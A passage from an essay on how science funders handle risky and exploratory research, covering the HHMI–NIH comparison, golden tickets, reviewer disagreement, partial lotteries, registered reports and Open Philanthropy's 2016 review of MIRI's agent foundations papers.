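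Azoulay and Greenblatt's main conclusion about incentives is that a risky project that failed can look the same afterwards as an idea that was never any good, when neither has produced a paper, patent or product. A scientist who expects reviewers to confuse the two has reason to choose a safe project. They cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them, though that is an easy thing to say in a survey. The NIH has dedicated programmes for risky work, but in 2021 their awards made up only 1.4% of comparable grants. Because a scientist can also lose a job or a laboratory over a failed project, Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders may have to change feedback, time horizons and job security together.

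### Funding the person instead of the project

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, offers scientists a contract that differs from the NIH's in all these respects. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists funded by the institute with similar ones who relied on the NIH.

The NIH funds a defined project, wants a detailed plan and preliminary results, and stops paying if the renewal fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints a person, usually for five years in the period studied, and lets them move the money to whatever looks promising. A scientist who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding while looking for other support. At renewal, Hughes investigators submit their five best papers and a short plan, then defend their work in person before a panel of eminent outsiders. The investigators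 published 29 papers on average in their first five years, so most of their output, including the failures, doesn't count toward renewal. They also criticize each other's work at annual meetings, whereas NIH grantees get little feedback between reviews.

Investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute believed that the first review was lenient, and Azoulay and colleagues confirmed that it was. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists with more papers were more likely to pass the second review but not the first.

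In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They approved the grant and advised him to drop that project. He was free to move the money, so he put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. He had strong results by the 1984 renewal and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, the NIH would have cut off his funding if he had failed. The case shows that grantees can redirect money during a grant and are then judged on their results at renewal. It doesn't show how often such a gamble succeeds, because we rarely hear about scientists who ignored the same advice and failed.

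Azoulay and colleagues use a small model to show why this freedom encourages exploration. A scientist works for two periods, on either a conventional project or a new one. Suppose the conventional project succeeds half the time, while the new project has a 40% chance of succeeding in both periods and otherwise fails in both. Two periods on the conventional project yield 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 success on average. If the grant ties her to one project, the new one yields 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she should avoid it. If she can return to the conventional project after a failure, starting with the new one yields 0.4 + 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1, so she should try it.

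In general, let *p* be the conventional project's chance of success, *q* the new project's initial chance, and *q*′ its chance after one success. If both projects take the same effort, the free scientist gains from exploring when *q*(*q*′ − *p*) > *p* − *q*. The left side is what she expects to gain later by continuing after a success, and the right side is what she gives up in the first period.

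### Matching the scientists

Howard Hughes investigators are already exceptional when appointed, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would be useless. Azoulay and colleagues instead started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants. They estimated each person's probability of appointment from field, gender, degree, earlier funding and highly cited papers, then removed people with no plausible counterpart, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

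They then gave more weight to prize winners who seemed more likely to be appointed Howard Hughes investigators. A prize winner with an estimated probability *p* of appointment received a weight proportional to *p* / (1 − *p*), so one with a 50% chance counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, so that any fixed difference in talent or temperament would cancel out.

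By this method, the appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, papers in the most cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the most cited 1% by 97%. The last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 23% to 215%. A simple before-and-after comparison without the weights puts that increase at 44%. Investigators' keywords also overlapped less with those of their earlier work, which suggests they had changed direction.

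Investigators also had more failures, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than their own least cited paper from before the appointment. By a comparable estimate, they published 25% more papers overall, so failures grew only a little faster than total output, which is not strong evidence of risk-taking. The evidence that they had more great successes is much stronger than the evidence that they failed at a higher rate.

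For the first three years, the two groups' output was about the same, and the prize winners may have been slightly ahead in highly cited papers. The investigators began to pull ahead only after four or five years.

One objection is that Howard Hughes picks people who were about to do great work anyway. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the two groups had followed similar paths before the appointments, that similar juries had chosen both, and that a funder who merely picked winners should not see more failures. Universities also nominate the candidates, so scientists who like to explore do not put themselves forward. These points answer the simple form of the objection well, though the evidence from failures is weaker than it looks. Azoulay and colleagues concede that juries might be skilled at spotting people who are ready to branch out, and Franzoni and Veugelers still consider it unclear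 whether selection or the contract produced the results.

Even if the programme caused the improvement, nobody can tell which part of it did. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gave its investigators more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than the NIH scientists.

### Longer grants without job security

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tested whether longer grants encourage risk-taking. They surveyed US professors, offering each a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asking how it would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points.

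The professors did not value longer grants highly either. On average they would give up about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, and they valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. They were answering questions about hypothetical grants and may have misjudged how they would behave with real ones. But their answers fit the Howard Hughes case better than they first seem to, because most of its investigators were close to tenure when appointed and knew that losing the appointment would not immediately close their labs.

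### A theorist who changes her question

Suppose the mathematician who wants to define a "goal" has no university post and lives on a twelve-month grant. After six months she decides that the word covers several unrelated things. She drops her question and starts asking which of those things a person overseeing an AI system would need to know about. When she applies for another year of funding around month nine, she has spent three months on the new question, which nobody agreed to fund.

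The NIH results suggest that if a researcher departs from her plan, the change will count against her at renewal even if she has written as much as someone who kept to theirs, and that warning of it in her first application won't help much. The results don't match her case exactly, because the pivoting measure compares a scientist's papers with their previous five years of work rather than with their plan. The closest cases are scientists who proposed familiar work and published something else, and they faced about the same penalty as others who pivoted.

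Short grants also mean she faces renewal more often. Over five years she needs four renewals, while a Howard Hughes investigator on a five-year term needs none. Even if she had the 84.5% chance that investigators had at their lenient first review, her chance of getting all four would be only 51%. If changing direction lowered her chance by 7 percentage points at each renewal, that would fall to 36%. And a funder that compares her with a steadier colleague after one year will be judging her over a period in which the Howard Hughes scientists showed no advantage.

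Laboratory science is a poor guide to how long the mathematician needs. When a biologist moves from yeast to mice, the whole lab has to retool, which may partly explain the delay in the Howard Hughes data. The mathematician can change her question in an afternoon, and six months may be enough to find out that a definition doesn't work. Franzoni and Veugelers think staged funding suits projects that can start small and run quick tests. They say such projects are rare in the natural sciences because so much research needs expensive equipment. Her work can start small, but it may not offer a quick test that a funder would accept.

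She may also find it easier to show that her failure was informative. NIH grant cycles produced seven or eight papers on average, and panels could judge the work partly by the number of papers and the journals they appeared in. She may have only one essay, which a reviewer would have to read. But if she abandoned a definition because of a counterexample, she can write the counterexample down and the reviewer can check it. That would help to distinguish an honest failure from a bad idea, provided the renewal form asks what she learned from the question she dropped as well as whether she answered it.

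Doubling her grant to two years is a bigger change than those Myers and Tham considered realistic, but their results give little reason to expect it to make someone without a secure job bolder. Promising her six months' pay if her renewal is refused might do more, because it addresses her fear. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute makes a similar promise, but its effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the contract.

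The hardest part of Howard Hughes's approach to copy is the later, stricter review. Howard Hughes can be patient at first because its panels can see whose papers changed a field after about ten years. Alignment funders get much weaker signals about conceptual work, a difficulty Open Philanthropy faced when it considered renewing its grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then worked on agent foundations. Unless reviewers can eventually tell good work from bad, patience with early failure could become indefinite support for an unproductive line of thought. Howard Hughes also chooses people who have already produced at least one major paper independently of their mentors. A funder that wants to back the mathematician as a person would have to do so before she has anything comparable.

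## Golden tickets, lotteries and other ways to choose when reviewers disagree

A funder with several reviewers has to turn their scores into one decision. Suppose it has money for one of two proposals, and the same three reviewers score both out of 10. Proposal A gets 7, 7 and 7, and proposal B gets 10, 8 and 2. A has the higher average, 7 to 6.67, although two of the three reviewers preferred B.

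At the NIH, according to Carson and colleagues, two to five reviewers generally study each application closely before a panel of about twenty scores it. The agency averages the scores and funds applications from the best score down until the money runs out, departing from that order about 5% of the time.

### Why averaging favours proposals nobody dislikes

An average gives a point of dislike the same weight as a point of enthusiasm, but near the top of the scale a critic can subtract more points than an enthusiast can add. If a proposal averages 7, one reviewer in three can raise the average by at most 1 point, by giving a 10, but can lower it by 2, by giving a 1. At 8, a hostile reviewer can subtract up to three and a half times as much as an enthusiast can add. The imbalance therefore grows as a fund becomes more competitive. After B's critic gave it a 2, the other two reviewers needed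 to give a 10 and a 9 just to match A's average.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) covers 227 biomedical applications that won funding out of 2,063 submitted. When reviewers of these winners disagreed, usually one had given a poor score that the others outweighed. Applications with a single enthusiast were mostly missing from the sample because their average scores had been too low to win.

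The case for averaging is that reviewers make mistakes, and mistakes tend to cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study which found that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. If B's 10 and 2 are both mistakes, 6.67 is a sensible estimate of its quality. But the reviewer who gave the 10 may have understood something the others missed, and averaging would lose that information. A funder can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

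### Golden tickets and the Villum Experiment

A golden ticket lets the reviewer who gave B a 10 have it funded despite the 2. The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder of science, has offered one since 2017 under the name "decisive vote". Its call for proposals, *Villum Experiment 2025*, justifies the vote on the grounds that panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem "unripe, too risky and even naive". Those words come close to describing an exploratory proposal, although the programme is for risky and unusual ideas in general.

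According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* page, applicants can ask for up to 2 million Danish kroner for up to two years. Three members of a 21-person panel assess each application without knowing who wrote it. They rate its originality, its potential impact and how unlikely it is to suit a conventional programme. Each panel member has one decisive vote, and the foundation's review form requires a written comment from anyone who casts it. About 50 proposals go forward, and the foundation "strives to grant all" those with a decisive vote. A working group then checks that each applicant's field broadly fits the project. No applicant had failed this check when the foundation wrote the page.

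With 21 votes and about 50 grants, votes can decide at most about two fifths of the awards, and they decide fewer in practice because some of the proposals they back would have won anyway. A vote is also more informative than a score, because a reviewer can give four proposals a 10 but vote for only one of them. The reviewer who is enthusiastic about B may well use the vote on another proposal.

A champion might be partial, backing a friend, a former student or a project that builds on their own work. Villum recruits its reviewers from outside Denmark, and its terms of reference forbid them to meet or coordinate their responses. These rules make favours between colleagues difficult. They do less to prevent favouritism towards a school of thought, because reviewers can tell which school even an anonymous proposal belongs to. Where reviewers can also identify the applicant, as they often could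 in agent foundations, a funder could still exclude close collaborators and require the champion to explain in writing what the other reviewers missed.

Funders also have to decide when reviewers use their tickets. CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel*, from a coalition of organisations that want to reform research assessment, considers letting them wait until the panel has discussed the proposals, so that they don't waste a ticket on one that would win anyway. But a reviewer who learns that everyone else dislikes a proposal may become less willing to back it. Lane and colleagues found that reviewers lower their scores after seeing lower ones, which suggests that this is a real danger. Villum's reviewers never confer, so they avoid this problem but waste some tickets on proposals that would have won anyway.

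There is little evidence on whether golden tickets find better projects. In *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023), scientists with Villum Experiment grants said the conditions felt less intrusive than those of mainstream grants and shaped how they did their research. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) uses the programme to study gender gaps. Wang knows of one published study of the decisive vote itself, and it covers how grantees perceive risk. None of these studies compares the later results of projects that won by a decisive vote with those of projects that won on their scores. The US National Science Foundation has proposed golden-ticket trials in its 2027 budget request, but without a plan to evaluate outcomes.

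### Whether divided scores are a good sign

A funder could also reward disagreement directly, by raising a proposal's average score when its reviewers' scores vary widely. Carson and colleagues' study doesn't show whether projects that divided reviewers did better. The NIH would not release individual reviewers' scores, so the researchers instead asked scientists which projects they would fund.

In the main experiment, 313 biomedical scientists who had held NIH grants ranked real project abstracts, four at a time. Each abstract came with thirty invented review scores, plus their average and spread. The scientists cared most about the average, but they also liked disagreement. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower if the variance, the mean squared distance of the scores from their average, was 1 higher. B's variance is (3.33² + 1.33² + 4.67²) / 3, or about 11.6, and A's is zero. At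 that rate B's disagreement is worth nearly 1.2 points, much more than the third of a point by which it trails, so B would win. (The rate comes from a nine-point scale and mostly less divided proposals, so this stretches it.)

Scientists whose own research was closest to a project had the strongest preference for projects that divided reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues had found that close experts gave the harshest scores. The two results are compatible, because an expert can score a proposal harshly and still think that a split among other reviewers is a reason to fund it. In a second experiment, scientists tended to drop the more divisive projects when the researchers cut the imaginary budget, but did not add divisive ones when it grew. Applying the scientists' preferences to several sets of review scores changed about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% with the closest experts' preferences.

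Nine percent of the invited scientists finished the survey, and they had no money at stake. Their answers show that many scientists dislike the rule their main funder uses, but not that the rule they prefer would select better research.

In the study by Barnett and colleagues, which does measure outcomes, applications with better average scores led to more citations, and the best-scoring ones earned about twice the average number. Disagreement among reviewers made no difference to the number of citations. It also didn't make citations more variable, which we would expect if reviewers had been disagreeing about long shots that occasionally succeed. But the sample contains few applications that only one reviewer was enthusiastic about, so the study mostly tests whether one hostile review predicts more citations.

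The most encouraging evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy technology, whose programme directors read outside reviews but can overrule them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined its choices from 2009 to 2015. Directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, particularly those with at least one strong supporter. About half of the funded projects were chosen despite low scores, and on average they did as well as the rest on short-term measures. The directors also read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, so they could see why reviewers disagreed. A formula that rewards widely spread scores would treat a dispute over a flawed method the same as a dispute over whether a question is worth asking.

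### Funding the runners-up instead

A grant awarded through a golden ticket could instead have gone to the next proposal in the ranking. Wang compares these two choices using papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Unlike grant data, ICLR's records include rejected work and its scores, and many rejected papers later appear elsewhere and are cited. The data cover 10,625 rejections between 2017 and 2024.

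Wang imagined the conference accepting 10% more papers each year and used several rules to choose them from the rejected papers. Wang measured each paper's outcome by its citation percentile among that year's submissions after two years. A third proposal, C, makes the rules easier to compare. It scores 10, 5 and 5, the same average as B, but has one enthusiast and two lukewarm reviewers, while B has two supporters and one critic.

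| Rule | First choice among A, B and C | Gain over a random draw, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | B and C tie | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Widest spread of scores | B | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone supporter | C | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The last rule, Wang's stand-in for a golden ticket, ranks papers by the gap between their best and second-best scores, adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers. Its choices did about as well as a random draw and 7.75 points worse than the runners-up. Ranking papers by their highest single score appears to work much better, but only because papers with one very high score tend to have good averages too. The advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average.

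Wang also compared pairs of papers from the same year with identical average scores, only one of which had at least one reviewer who scored it above the estimated bar for acceptance. Across 698 pairs, the difference in later citations was 0.17 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Knowing that a paper had a champion therefore did not improve on the average score as a predictor of later citations.

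B is an awkward case for this debate because only one reviewer opposed it. The rule that rewards spread, which would choose B over C, did 3 points better than the lone-supporter rule but did not clearly beat a random draw. This is weak evidence that a funder rescuing divided proposals should start with those that most reviewers liked.

The comparison uses a gap in scores to stand for a reviewer's decision to use a ticket. ICLR's reviewers had no tickets, and a reviewer with only one ticket might use knowledge that the scores don't reflect, so papers chosen with real tickets could do better than the runners-up. Wang also could not find citations for 30% of the rejected papers, and the result could change if lone supporters were right about those papers unusually often. When there were places for only 1% as many papers as had been accepted, the runners-up's advantage could not be distinguished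 from zero.

The result could also reverse for a funder that mainly wants breakthroughs. Suppose ten runners-up all reach the 60th percentile and are worth 1 unit each. Of ten golden-ticket projects, nine reach the 40th percentile and are worth nothing, while one ranks first and is worth 20. The golden-ticket projects are worth twice as much in total, but their average percentile is only 46, compared with 60 for the runners-up. Average percentiles don't reflect the difference in value because a paper cannot rank higher than first, however important it is. Wang acknowledges that a result about averages doesn't settle what happens at the extreme. Barnett and colleagues did not find more variable outcomes among proposals that divided reviewers, which is slight evidence against golden tickets producing more breakthroughs.

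Machine learning is closer to alignment than medicine is, but ICLR's reviewers read finished papers, while a champion of an exploratory proposal has to guess what the applicant will find. Nobody has tested whether such guesses are better or worse than a panel's average. Until someone does, a funder with money for one more grant has better evidence for choosing the runner-up. A funder that introduces golden tickets anyway could learn something by tracking the displaced proposals as well as the ones funded by ticket.

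### Partial lotteries

A funder might instead decide that 7 and 6.67 are too close to separate and hold a partial lottery, giving A and B a 50% chance each. Some funders draw among all proposals that pass a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among them. It objects that a proposal can lose to a clearly worse one under this method. For example, A could win the draw over a third proposal that scored 9, 9 and 9. Other funders fund the best proposals outright, reject the worst and draw among those in between.

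The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science in the UK, has used this method since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows judge whether each application is good enough. About 60% pass, and a draw decides which of those are funded. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%, so an application that passed had roughly a one in three chance of being funded.

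In *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the British Academy reports that applications rose by about 70%. Researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Both shares rose by six percentage points, which suggests that the trial mostly affected who applied. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

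The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme is closer to what an alignment funder might want. It funds early, unconventional basic research, mostly with grants of €100,000 to €190,000, and tells applicants that failure is acceptable. The programme funded 107 of 1,135 applications in five calls, according to *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026).

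Two members of the fund's board first score each anonymous application from 1 to 5. Applications that average about 4 or more go into Group A. Those with lower averages go into Group B if their two scores differ by more than 2 points, and into Group C otherwise. In one call with about 220 applications, 50 to 60 went into Group A and around 10 into Group B. Two members of an international jury must read each application in Group A, but applications in the other groups are read only if a jury member volunteers. The jury picks some proposals to fund outright and marks others as worthy of funding. The board then picks winners by lottery from those marked as worthy, funding about as many this way as the jury funded outright.

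Proposal B's scores, halved, would be 5, 4 and 1. If the two supporters were the board members who read it, it would average 4.5 and get a full reading. If one of the readers was the critic, it would go into Group B and depend on a volunteer. The outcome would still depend on who read it first, although Group B gives it a better chance than a strict cut-off would.

Vingre and colleagues surveyed applicants and analysed their publications. They found that 81% of winners and 57% of losers accepted the lottery as a method for this programme, but about half of each group thought it raised the risk of funding poor projects. Among unsuccessful applicants, 37% said they would not pursue the idea further. Applicants who lose only in the draw get feedback and, unlike other rejected applicants, may resubmit the following year. This rule directly reduces premature rejection, and a funder could copy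 it without a lottery.

The evaluation also concludes that the lottery helped novel research. Applicants whose earlier papers combined fields in unusual ways were more likely to win the draw, and applicants with highly cited papers were less likely to. But a fair draw can't favour either kind of applicant, so these differences must come from luck or from how the statistical model grouped the applications. A lottery can, however, stop a jury from favouring well-cited people among proposals it already considers fundable.

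The jury does not seem to have avoided risk either. Of the applicants it funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea had a significant chance of failing, compared with 46% of those in the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. Only 69 people in the first two groups answered, and those who won funding already knew the result. Still, telling reviewers to seek out risk appears to have had some effect before any draw took place. The funded projects' citations varied more than those of the fund's conventional grants, as intended, but the programme differs from those grants in so many ways that nobody can attribute this to the lottery.

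In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre adds that researchers felt less pressure to present a fully predictable plan, and that some were unsure whether their original question could be answered. These projects were therefore more exploratory than most in the evidence from science. But the programme still required a clearly defined project with a convincing description of its aims and methods, so the hypothetical mathematician who wants to define a "goal" might have struggled to apply.

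### Who gets into the draw

A lottery is fair only to the proposals that enter it. If a funder admits only proposals that average 6.8 or more, A enters and B does not, so the average score still decides between them. Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, ask whether human biases simply move to the threshold. The threshold mattered far more than the draw in a small trial they describe at the University of Leeds, where reviewers rejected 14 of 26 applications, funded 6 outright and sent 6 to a draw for one remaining grant.

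To enter the lottery at Leeds, an application needed aims that were "clear and achievable within the given timescale". That is reasonable for the projects the university had in mind, but it would exclude many exploratory proposals before the draw. One reviewer also realised that passing more applications would reduce the chances of the others, which gives a reviewer with a favourite a reason to be strict with its rivals.

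The British Academy's figures may also show the effect of a threshold. Under the lottery, Asian and British Asian researchers still had a slightly smaller share of awards than of applications. A fair draw can't cause a lasting gap, so if the gap is more than rounding or luck, it arose when fellows decided who qualified. In Austria, the chair of the 1000 Ideas jury was concerned that the board members who do the first screening are more likely than the foreign jury to recognise applicants. Another reviewer said that only seven other people could do the same kind of work, and reported guessing an applicant's identity correctly once and wrongly once. Vingre and colleagues recommend a separate first screening that is explicitly blind to identity.

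A sharp threshold also gives single reviewers a lot of power. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. A one-point change in one review could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. With a cut-off at 6.8, B has no chance, but if its critic gave it a 3 instead of a 2, it would tie with A and have a 0.5 chance.

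They propose making the chance rise gradually with the score. Each proposal's chance is *w* × score + *b*, limited to the range 0 to 1. The funder chooses the slope *w*, then sets *b* so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With one grant and a slope of 0.3 per point, A gets a 55% chance and B gets 45%. If the critic raises B's score from 2 to 3, both get 50%, so one point now shifts B's chance by 5 percentage points instead of 50. A steeper slope favours higher scores more, and a slope of 0 gives every proposal the same chance.

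This removes the sharp cutoff, but it still ranks B by its average score. To protect proposals that divide reviewers, a funder has to change which proposals qualify. Barnett and colleagues mention a design in which the funder first pays for every proposal that reviewers agree is excellent, then draws at random among those that divided reviewers but earned some high scores. B would enter that draw, but A would not, because no reviewer scored it highly.

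How many others would enter the draw depends on the panel. In Wang's data, 62% of the papers ICLR rejected had at least one reviewer above the estimated acceptance threshold, so admitting them all would have made the draw nearly meaningless. In part of one Swiss funding call, the figure was 22% of unfunded proposals. A small alignment fund could require a champion to defend the proposal in a paragraph, which would limit the number of entries and give the funder something to check. A lottery would still save little time, because it spares panels long arguments about proposals near the funding line, and a fund with one or two evaluators spends most of its effort on understanding the proposals.

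### Approving the study before the money

A funder can also change what reviewers judge, rather than how their scores are combined. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, propose combining grant review with preregistration, in which researchers commit to a study plan before they collect data. Their proposal uses a format called the registered report, in which the researcher sends a journal the question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. If reviewers find the design sound, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the plan. The study then becomes eligible for funding.

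A funder could pay for every plan that certain journals accept, review plans together with a journal, or give successful researchers a voucher to redeem at a participating agency. It could also hold a lottery among accepted plans or let other scientists vote. Bornmann and Schweiger expect these arrangements to help risky research, because reviewers who judge only the design need not worry about wasting a grant. Applicants refused money would still have a published plan, and funders would have a record of some of the ideas they turned down. Bornmann and Schweiger have not tested any of these arrangements and suggest pilot programmes.

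Whether it would help B depends on why the critic gave it a 2. If the critic objected to the choice of control group, the applicant could fix that before the funding decision. If the critic thought the question was pointless, a better design would not help much.

The method suits work with a fixed hypothesis. Researchers testing whether debate helps judges reach correct answers can specify the questions, judges and comparison in advance. The debate team has no data to analyse, but it could register its theorem and its fallback result.

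The mathematician has no hypothesis to register. If she invented one to qualify, she would lose the journal's promise by moving to a better question. Registered reports are valuable because they stop researchers from changing their hypothesis to fit the results, but most of her job is changing the question in response to what she learns. She could publish a list of cases that any definition of a "goal" must handle, which would let reviewers judge her progress without committing her to an answer in advance. However, that list might also have to change as she worked.

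## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research, 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose work was a lot like the hypothetical mathematician's. MIRI had turned to full-time technical research in 2013, mostly on agent foundations. It worked outside academia and its papers often belonged to no established subfield, so few people had the background to judge them. Open Philanthropy set up an extensive review and published its reasoning.

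### How the review worked

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a large grant would mostly pay for hiring and it wanted to know what another new researcher might contribute. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

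Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It asked these outside reviewers how novel and difficult the results were and what they added to the understanding of reasoning, but it required only the advisors to judge whether the work would make AI safer.

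MIRI thought the fifth result, logical induction, was the most impressive. MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, instead wrote reviews of a presentation on it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, the staff and advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

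The review form included a question about how long it would take someone else to get similar results. The answers varied widely, as Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows. One paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, got a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

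*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on predicting the results of long computations, did much worse. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that a junior professor or postdoc would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly, and found gaps in the proof. The two also disagreed about whether the paper had earlier work to build on. One listed a series of earlier studies and said the framework in those studies would have been enough, while the other thought the problem was too new for any to exist.

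### The verdict and the money

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-proving paper as the main exception. Open Philanthropy compared the five results with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

Most of them also did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, and the resulting systems don't reason by anything like formal proof. Open Philanthropy called its own view of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative".

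Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own judgement of the research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who were clearly qualified to assess MIRI's work. Christiano had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, the experts closest to a proposal's topic gave the lowest scores. Open Philanthropy suggested that Christiano might understand the problem more deeply, but he had also co-written a paper with MIRI researchers, so he may have been more sympathetic to their approach. If the research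 was better than it looked, a grant would be especially valuable, because ordinary science funders were unlikely to support it.

Open Philanthropy also hoped the grant would bring more technical people into the field, and it valued having some who expected standard approaches to fail. It thought MIRI's research might improve, since some of MIRI's staff had begun a second agenda closer to machine learning. Other reasons concerned what MIRI had already done. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values since at least 2001, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI's senior staff had also put a lot of time into the review. The $500,000 grant was therefore larger than Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research alone would have justified.

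Open Philanthropy felt that a case could be made for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

A frank public review can also affect how much other donors give. MIRI's fundraiser that autumn raised $589,248 from 251 donors, short of its basic target of $750,000. Gregory Lewis, a critic who commented on the appeal, speculated that Open Philanthropy's report had put some donors off. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought some might instead be expecting Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's needs. Later donations made up the shortfall.

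### A forecast of bad reviews

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares (2016) published his predictions and a reply to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*.

| Paper | Soares's estimate of the chance that an outside reviewer would rate it "good" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
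| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | One thought it added very little, and the other found gaps in the proof |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | Its only outside reviewer called it an important milestone |
| *Optimal Predictors* (a draft) | 25% | Very mixed reviews |

Soares was right that most outsiders would be unimpressed. But he gave the paper that did best only a one-in-ten chance. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. A MIRI researcher later posted clarifications of that proof.

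MIRI also predicted more broadly that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the bad reviews were weak evidence that it hadn't. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group has made progress, and that a reviewer will be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. A bad review should then lower the funder's estimate only from 50% to 47%. A good review should raise it to 67%, because good reviews are twice as likely if the group has made progress.

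But a group with poor results could make the same prediction, so it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. Lewis pointed out that Dewey had worked with MIRI before and still wasn't convinced after 100 hours. He considered weak research a much better explanation than misunderstanding, and wrote that the appeal to misunderstanding made MIRI seem more like a "mystical tradition" than a research group.

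Soares partly blamed himself. MIRI had sent two of the papers because together they illustrated an important difficulty, not because either was impressive alone, and he had expected Open Philanthropy to give the reviews of those two less weight. He called this "an honest miscommunication". MIRI had also submitted a paper that it expected academics to rate more highly. Soares gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

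Soares's conversations with Dewey also went wrong. Dewey asked which specific failure an AI system would exhibit if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have said that MIRI mostly did not choose its research that way. Partway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares discovered many misunderstandings. Some of the 100 hours had evidently been wasted, and an earlier summary would have been an easy way to save them.

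### A framework the reviewers did not share

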